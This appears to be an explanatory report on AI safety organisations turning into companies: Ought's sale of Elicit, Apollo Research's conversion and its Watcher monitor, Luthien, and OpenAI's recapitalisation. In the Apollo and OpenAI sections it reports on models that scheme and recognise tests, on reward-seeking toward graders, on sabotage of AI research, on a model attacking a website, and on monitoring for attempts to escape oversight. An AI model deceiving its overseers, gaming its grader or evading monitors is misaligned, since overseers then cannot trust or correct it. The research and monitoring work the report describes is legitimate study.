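Donors gave Ought about $13.2 million in the six financial years to February 2023, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a summary of its tax returns. In the year to February 2023, Ought spent $3.1 million, twice as much as the year before, and earned only $4,000 from services. More than a third of its spending went on information technology, according to Siviq's *Ought Inc*, another summary of tax data. Ought ended that year with net assets of $5.7 million, enough for about 22 months at that year's rate of spending, but it would have needed much larger grants to expand Elicit quickly.

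### The sale and its unpublished terms

Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, as directors with no conflict of interest in the new company, decided to sell. Ought says that nonprofit lawyers advised them and that they had an independent valuation of the intellectual property. The board argued that Elicit could raise money and expand as a company. It also considered the sale prudent for Ought's finances because of the value of the shares Ought received.

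Ought changed its leadership shortly before the sale. Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August. Stuhlmüller went on to run Elicit.

Stuhlmüller had also been Ought's sole member in the year to February 2023, according to Siviq. This gave him the exclusive right to elect its directors and to vote as a member on any sale of substantially all its assets. If Ought hadn't changed this by the time of the sale, someone on the buyer's side had the sole power to elect the directors who sold Elicit. The price may still have been fair, and the valuation was a safeguard, but outsiders can't check the result.

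Neither Ought nor Elicit announced the price, the valuation or the size of Ought's stake. In their announcements, they also didn't say whether Ought received common or preferred shares, whether it had protection against dilution, or whether it could still use the software in its own research. ProPublica's summary doesn't show the price either, because it lists no income from selling assets in the year of the sale.

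Elicit announced its $9 million seed round on September 25, 2023. Fifty Years led the round, and the other investors included GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The round raised about two-thirds as much as donors had given Ought in six years.

### Elicit's growth

In February 2025, Elicit raised another $22 million in a Series A led by the venture firms Spark Capital and Footwork, at a valuation of $100 million. More than 400,000 researchers were using it every month, up from more than 200,000 at the time of the seed round. If these counts are comparable with the 10,000 from August 2022, Elicit grew fastest while it belonged to a charity. By October 2026, Elicit advertised that over 5 million researchers trusted it, which is probably a total rather than a monthly figure.

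Elicit also began to look for customers outside universities. When it announced the Series A, it named MicroGenDX, a company that used Elicit to find and analyze studies in its field, and VDI/VDE, a consulting firm for governments and businesses. Elicit planned to expand from academic research to decisions in many industries. In October 2025, it announced a SOC 2 certification, which business customers often want as evidence of data security.

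In February 2025, according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, Elicit launched a tool for systematic reviews, which try to find and assess all the studies on a question. Elicit later added a way for other software to use its search and a research agent that gathers evidence and produces reports, charts and slides. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) announced shared projects in which teams and AI agents can work together.

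Elicit calls itself the most accurate AI product for scientific research. The evidence for this depends on what Elicit is compared with. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which the relevant papers are known. Elicit found 60.3% of those papers in its first 50 results, and the best of four web search services found 40.3%. Prasad worked for Elicit, but restricted the web services to academic sources to make the comparison fairer.

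Elicit does less well against the thorough searches that experts carry out for published reviews. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a larger share of Elicit's results is relevant, but it misses more of the relevant papers, and its results have varied when researchers repeated a search. Elicit also makes enough mistakes when extracting data that people still need to check its work, according to the wiki.

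### Ought after the sale

Ought expected minimal operations for a few years, and it spent only $43,510 in the year to February 2025, according to Siviq. It has not closed. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* still lists it as a 501(c)(3) charity, and Ought still invites donations for AI alignment on its website.

Ought's accounts contain two large changes that the public summaries don't explain. In the year to February 2024, its net assets fell from $5.7 million to $2 million, although it spent only $250,000 more than it received, which leaves about $3.5 million of the fall unaccounted for. The following year, Ought reported $8.2 million in revenue and its net assets rose to $10.1 million. A charity doesn't normally count a rise in the value of shares it still holds as revenue on its tax return, so Ought probably received a donation or sold something, perhaps part of its stake in Elicit.

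If most of the $10.1 million is cash, Ought could restart and fund about three years of work at its 2023 spending level without waiting for Elicit to return profits. If most of it is Elicit shares, Ought would first have to find a buyer for them.

The Series A also reduced Ought's percentage of Elicit unless Ought had protection against dilution or bought more shares. The new investors received 22% of the company if the $100 million valuation included their money, and 18% if it didn't. If Ought held 5% after the round, its shares would be worth $5 million to $6 million at that valuation. Ought could receive much less if it held common shares and Elicit sold for a modest price.

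### What became of the research

Elicit adopted Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning and kept some of its approach. Its systematic review tool finds papers, screens them and extracts data in separate stages, and it shows quotations that support the data. Elicit's reports cite a source for individual sentences. Users can therefore check one small claim at a time, much as in the double-blind example.

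But process supervision also concerns how developers train a system, and outsiders can't tell how Elicit tunes its models or how much it relies on users' ratings. Ought's example of outcome supervision was a search engine tuned to return documents that users rate highly. Elicit's research agent probably also makes more choices between the user's question and the final report, so users have more to check.

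Ought wanted AI to help with long-term forecasting, AI policy and alignment research. In 2025, Elicit still described its work partly in these terms, warning that AI could reshape the global economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to respond. But the customers it named work mainly in science and consulting. The number of people who use Elicit to study AI risk is not public.

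The clearest loss is Ought's independent research program, since $43,510 a year would not pay for one researcher. Elicit publishes research, but Prasad's evaluation measures how well the product finds papers. It doesn't address Ought's harder question of whether systems built from small, checkable steps can keep up with end-to-end systems as AI becomes more capable.

Other researchers could still use the work that Ought had published. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) cites both *Iterated Decomposition* and Ought's tutorial on factored cognition. It studies whether splitting a question into parts makes a model's stated reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on process based supervision 1*, also refers to Ought's work. In January 2025 its author added that the idea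 was now also called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," or MONA.

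## Apollo Research and Luthien: conversions of 2026

Apollo Research kept its research program when it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, whereas Ought had left most of its own behind. Apollo works for some of the companies whose models it evaluates, so the need for revenue could affect its findings as well as its choice of projects.

### What Apollo told donors in 2023

Apollo started in London in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity, which it planned to leave after 6 to 12 months. Apollo said in its founding announcement that it might then become a nonprofit or a PBC, depending on how much donors gave and whether it found a product that both sold and increased safety, such as paid audits or tools for inspecting how models work internally. But it warned that trying to maximize profits from such services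 would create "obvious perverse incentives," and said it would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money.

Apollo was more definite that summer, when it asked for about $600,000 on Manifund to hire three more people. It wrote in the request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that it planned to become a PBC within a year and would consider private investors if evaluations looked profitable and donations fell short. Marcus Abramovitch, a grantmaker on Manifund, strongly supported Apollo but preferred that it become a nonprofit instead of a company selling audits.

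Donors therefore had fair warning, although Apollo announced the change about a year and a half later than planned.

### Why it left its sponsor

Apollo had less money than it wanted from the start. In mid-2023 it had raised roughly $2 million and thought it could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year. It estimated that its salaries were between a half and a tenth of those at the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy granted it $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and later another $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research general support*). At the end of 2024, Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit to giving millions regularly, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

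The announcement of January 20, 2026 doesn't mention this difficulty. Apollo Research gave three other reasons:

- Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and a nonprofit would find it hard to keep up.
- Safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, and a company could grow larger.
- Apollo expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market, which it wanted to build and shape.

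Apollo Research needed investors because it wanted a product team before it had customers to pay for one. Demand for evaluations alone is a weak reason to become a company, because a charity can sell them. The British government's AI Safety Institute contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception while Apollo was still a nonprofit project.

### The seed round and the purchase

Apollo's seed round was meant to pay for the product. Nine other investors joined Fifty Years in the round: Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, the Safe AI Fund, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. They offered more money than Apollo accepted. None of them develops advanced AI models.

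The announcement doesn't give the price the PBC paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property or name the outside valuation firm. Apollo wrote that "we" engaged the firm, so it's unclear whether someone with no stake in the new company chose it on the nonprofit's behalf.

Apollo set up a separate product team and also planned to expand its research, which donors would still partly fund. It reserved a board seat for a director with a special mandate to put the mission first, and gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher.

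In January, Apollo had not decided what to do with the nonprofit. It intended to spend the remaining funds on the nonprofit's mission, for example on building the field of evaluations or on policy for AI systems that escape human control. The PBC works on the same subjects, so the nonprofit could end up paying the company, and someone independent of the company would have to decide whether the price was fair. None of Apollo's later blog posts, which run to October 2026, is about the nonprofit.

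### Watcher

Apollo introduced its product, Watcher, four weeks after announcing the conversion. Watcher analyzes records of what AI coding agents do and flags more than twenty kinds of failure, including ignored instructions, deception and dangerous code, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Engineers can follow several agents at once, and security teams can search past activity for recurring problems. Tailscale, a networking company, provides a gateway that collects these records from a whole organization. By May, Watcher could also block an action before the agent completed it.

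Apollo Research reported in a hiring post that many organizations were using Watcher and advertised four jobs on the product team. By December 2026, according to Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month. Apollo describes the users as multinational enterprises and fast-growing companies that build agents. It names none of them and gives no revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how many pay or whether the product could support Apollo's research.

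Apollo says it works on problems whose solutions should carry over to much more capable AI. Watcher looks for attempts to escape oversight, which would matter more in such systems, and for everyday problems such as leaked passwords. However, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes Watcher as "an AI security tool." Coordinal's founder had concluded that investors mostly wanted security software, and customers may care much more about leaked passwords than about attempts to escape oversight.

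### Output before and after

Apollo's main subject is scheming, which means that an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers often ask Apollo to test a new model for scheming and include the results in a system card, the report they publish about the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 such entries up to July 2026:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Total |
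|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2026, to July | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

There are six entries for 2026, all from after the conversion, compared with three for the same months of 2025. Evaluation work therefore did not shrink, although part of the increase may reflect how often developers released models. Only five of the six are assessments, because Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

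Apollo seems to be publishing research papers less often. The same page lists seven papers and notes from January to September 2025 and three newer ones. Apollo published another on December 3, 2026, about which traits become more common as a model trains. Counting papers is a crude measure, because a short note counts as much as a year's work and the monitoring team publishes separately. One substantial result came from a July 2026 paper, which found that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, made models more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward.

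Apollo also changed its research agenda. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations of existing models became the second priority because they can't show what the next generation will do. The first priority became a "science of scheming," which studies whether future models will develop unwanted goals by default and whether training against those goals will fail. This change is some evidence against mission drift, since Apollo had ready buyers for evaluations and probably has fewer for basic research. But it could also be that Apollo can afford this research only because of the seed round and remaining grants, and would have to give it up if money ran short.

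Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up half of Apollo's founding agenda, but the May update mentions no separate team for it. The newest interpretability paper on Apollo's list is from early 2025, a year before the conversion, so the new legal form probably did not cause the decline in this work.

Apollo expanded its policy work. It planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified in the US Senate that September. It published governance papers in May and June, one of which mapped how using AI for AI research could lead to a loss of control. In November it urged policymakers to find out how far AI companies were handing important decisions to their own systems. Apollo now has a commercial interest in some of its policy advice, because it would be one of the few organizations ready to sell outside assessments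 of AI models if governments required them. The advice may still be right, and donors pay for some of it.

### Evaluations inside OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, Apollo began to put more emphasis on embedded evaluations, in which outside researchers work inside an AI company while it trains and uses its models. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model could also do damage inside the company before anyone outside tests it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

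Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI announced a first phase with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

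Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

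Critics thought the assessors' access to OpenAI was too narrow. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

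Apollo had called for "employee-equivalent access" seven weeks earlier. It had also warned, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the access they needed. Apollo may have accepted less access because it needed revenue, but METR, a charity, joined the same program. Both may have preferred limited access to none.

### Taking money from the companies it judges

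Apollo published its rules on conflicts of interest eight weeks before the conversion, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger, established industries, and treats the arrangement as suitable until the field has better mechanisms. It also has four rules:

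- It refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organization out of the evaluation of that organization.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The first rule prevents a developer from paying extra for a good verdict, but the developer can still take its business elsewhere after a bad one. If an evaluator earned $4 million of its $10 million in revenue from one developer, many of its staff could lose their jobs if that client left, even if no contract mentioned a result. OpenAI accounts for 12 of Apollo's 16 system card entries, though Apollo hasn't published what share of its revenue comes from OpenAI. In a paper on assessing training runs, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators should spread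 their work across several developers, and that this requires such assessments to become normal practice instead of an arrangement with one cooperative company.

Watcher creates a second conflict. Apollo gives priority to customers at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. A subscription is neither a grant nor an investment, so the published rules would seem to allow it, although Apollo's full internal policy may be stricter. If OpenAI used Watcher, Apollo could find itself judging its own product when it assessed whether OpenAI would detect a scheming model. To address a similar problem, US law has since 2002 barred financial auditors from designing financial information systems for the listed companies they audit. Apollo could likewise refuse to sell Watcher to any developer whose models it is evaluating.

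METR avoids both conflicts because it takes no money from AI companies, so a developer can't punish it by cutting its fees. But it therefore relies on donors, and wealthy developers get its assessments without paying the full cost. METR also still needs developers' permission to see anything. Its first assessment in the OpenAI program covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR will set its own priorities within the access the two agree on.

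Nonprofits that rely on donations can also have ties to AI developers. Open Philanthropy's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who directed $100,000 to Apollo through Manifund in 2023, now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

An evaluator with shares can also receive a purchase offer from a company it assesses. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Apollo's owners could profit from a similar offer, while METR has no owners.

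Apollo's published findings since the conversion show no obvious leniency toward AI companies. It reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had studied, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. Its joint work with OpenAI also found that, as training progressed, models increasingly followed their grader's preferences over the user's instructions. But leniency would be hard to spot from outside, since Apollo could choose not to run a test. Apollo also advertises itself on its home page with praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

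### Luthien

Luthien's conversion was quicker and more improvised. Its founders, Jai Dhyani and Scott Wofford, got a place in Seldon Lab's second batch, which ran in San Francisco from January to April 2026 and required participants to be for-profit. In a preview version of its announcement, Luthien gave two more reasons for converting: grants moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, and companies were adopting coding agents so fast that it needed to release products as soon as possible. The nonprofit's tax status was also still pending.

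The founders contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and settled each grant separately, but the announcement doesn't give the results. Case-by-case talks are practical for a group with few donors, one of whom might ask for unspent money back while another might agree to support the company. The founders kept shares with seven votes each and postponed filling a board seat meant to protect the mission.

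Unlike Apollo, Luthien saw no intellectual property to buy from its nonprofit. The founders assigned their inventions directly to the PBC, which gave it whatever they owned but does not by itself show that the nonprofit owned nothing. Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns the code that employees write as part of their job. If Dhyani and Wofford wrote some of Luthien's code as employees of the nonprofit, the nonprofit might have had a claim to fair payment. The sum would probably have been small for such early software, but donations to the nonprofit may have paid for some of the code.

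## OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that nobody could profit from. Since October 2025, the charity has held about a quarter of a company that has no cap on investors' returns. The charity still appoints the company's directors.

### The charity and the profit cap

OpenAI's founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk gave $38 million. In its first tax filings, OpenAI described its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

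OpenAI's 2019 partnership capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their money, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

First-round investors put in over $100 million, so they could receive more than $10 billion before reaching their caps, beyond which returns would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI has not published the caps for later investors. The nonprofit's right to the excess would be worth a lot only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Its founders thought this was possible if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people.

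The nonprofit's board managed the partnership, and Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. But the nonprofit's ordinary financial stake was small. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who campaigned against the restructuring, cites a November 2023 Reuters report that the stake was about 2%. Microsoft reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

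### The board's failed attempt to remove Altman

The nonprofit's board used its control to fire Altman in November 2023, but a staff revolt brought him back within days. Reuters reported at the time that some investors also considered suing the board.

The legal structure stayed the same, and the nonprofit's board could still legally fire the chief executive. But the board had learned that in practice it could not do so against the staff's wishes, at least when it gave them little explanation.

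### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024, investors agreed to put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. Gioino reports that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, without caps on profits. Eldar and Ørberg argue that a minority investor can steer a company controlled by a charity. This deal fits their argument well, because the investors could press for a new structure without having a vote on it.

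On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed that a PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. In January 2025, the press reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's latest valuation of $157 billion, but only 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was trying to raise more money.

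Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also involved. Former employees, lawyers and advocacy groups wrote open letters against the plan.

OpenAI gave up part of its restructuring plan on May 5, 2025. The nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, but OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. In September, OpenAI's chairman announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and argued that the change would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old claims on profit for shares, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

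### What the attorneys general required

Bonta had a say because OpenAI has charitable assets in California. Jennings had one because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law she represents its beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Both agreed not to object to the recapitalization if OpenAI met certain conditions. The main ones appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed, and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

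- The nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest."
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the PBC. It can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.
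- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of the nonprofit's special rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change. The memorandum gives him no express veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop a change he opposed.

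The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts as long as the nonprofit holds them. The nonprofit's board could choose to give them up. While the nonprofit holds the shares, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create more Class N shares.

The safety rule might not cover lobbying. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion, but the committee finds that it could help attackers shut down power grids. The PBC's directors aren't allowed to count the $10 billion when they decide whether to release it. But they might be free to weigh the cost to shareholders when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule didn't explicitly cover lobbying.

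The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The chair may attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives the information that PBC directors regularly get. Zico Kolter was the first chair under the new structure. The PBC must also give the nonprofit the staff, research and AI models the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, its board decides.

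OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law doesn't require of an ordinary PBC.

### The mission statement

Since the directors must consider only the mission on safety matters, its wording could become important in a dispute. Gioino found six versions in OpenAI's tax filings:

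| Tax years | Main change in the wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, help build "safe AI technology" and share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | No promise to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Minor edits |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" instead of advancing digital intelligence |
| 2022–2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
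| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The last version contains no form of the word "safe" and drops the promise to be free of the need for a financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argued that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI had said when it announced the restructuring that the words changed "to serve the same goal."

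The short version uses nearly the same words as OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not write it for the recapitalization. The attorneys general also required the PBC to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission, which include long-term safety. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the Charter isn't part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that this promise legally binds the company.

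### What the foundation and Microsoft own

In October 2025, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%, worth about $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's stake was worth nearly ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested.

The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI would then be worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI didn't announce how many shares the warrant covers. At the end of 2025, the foundation held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These rights are presumably the warrant.

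OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion and a 27% stake about $230 billion. If OpenAI has issued new shares since the recapitalization, the stakes would be smaller and worth less. The valuation also predates that autumn's fall in AI shares.

Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends mainly on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion in profits under the old structure, and all profits beyond that. These terms are invented because the real caps are secret, and the example ignores the warrant and future dilution.

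| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $320 billion | $338 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is merely one of the world's most profitable companies, but much worse off if it becomes as profitable as its founders thought AGI might make it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, similarly argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes him as writing, "They shouldn't sell it cheap."

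OpenAI could answer that investors would not have supplied enough money under the old caps, in which case the $10 trillion might never exist. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, and Bonta agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Outsiders can't check that assurance without knowing the terms of the old caps.

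### The dispute over the outcome

The following comparison draws mainly on Not For Private Gain:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | PBC's own board, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | PBC's board, with directors appointed by the nonprofit and a nonprofit veto on safety and security |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | At best, a balance between them | Mission only on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
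| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, or $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right beyond the veto and the choice of directors |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | In the Charter | No mention | In the Charter, which the PBC adopted |
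| Attorneys general | Oversight of the nonprofit, and through it the business | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversight of the nonprofit's powers and of OpenAI's commitments |

Critics compare the new structure with the one from 2019. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the new structure "impermissible" because it subordinates the nonprofit to the company. Not For Private Gain considered it a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It thought the public's most painful loss was the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, since OpenAI had created its commercial arm to pay for that goal.

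The attorneys general compared the resulting structure with OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight role entirely. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security." In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today."

Much of the disagreement is about whether the nonprofit will use its powers. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Directors who had just approved a product as members of one board would have to reassess it as members of the other. The attorneys general required yearly training on these divided duties, but the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

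Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The required support would fall to about 83% if dilution or sales reduced the foundation's stake to 20%.

The committee had four members when the deal closed, all part-time directors. Not For Private Gain questioned whether they could oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. A document from September 2024 sets out some of the committee's powers, but OpenAI hasn't published it. The warrant could also make the members reluctant to delay a release, because the foundation gets the extra shares only if OpenAI grows fast enough.

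The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second nonprofit director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. Seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been on Ought's board, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He meets Delaware's condition if he stays off the PBC's board. He might not meet California's, which specifies a "current" director and could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

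Christiano has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% chance within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted others to judge OpenAI by results they could verify.

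The nonprofit has much less formal power than it had in 2019. But the old structure was weaker than it looked, because the board fired a popular chief executive in 2023 and couldn't keep him out. Delaying a model might be easier, since staff could accept a delay without choosing between the board and their leader. The veto is therefore a real safeguard if the committee learns of a danger in time and is willing to cost the company a great deal of money.

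### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning the charity he had funded into a business for private gain. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

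The deciding issue was whether Musk had sued within a three-year time limit. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, in his account, OpenAI removed the profit caps. OpenAI argued that he sued too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had created the for-profit in 2019. Its lawyers also portrayed the suit as an attempt to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company Musk had founded.

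On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had committed such a breach, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

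OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the verdict was substantive, not technical. The verdict did reject Musk's account of when he could have sued, but neither it nor the agreement with California establishes that the restructuring was lawful. The agreement leaves other litigation unaffected.

Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and a lot of evidence supported the jury's answer. No ruling on an appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

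### The share listing and the foundation's grants

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Conditions for a listing were less favorable in the autumn. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections.

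A listing would let the foundation sell shares more easily. At the time of the recapitalization, the foundation committed $25 billion to health and technical work on "AI resilience," without saying when it would spend the money. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In December 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

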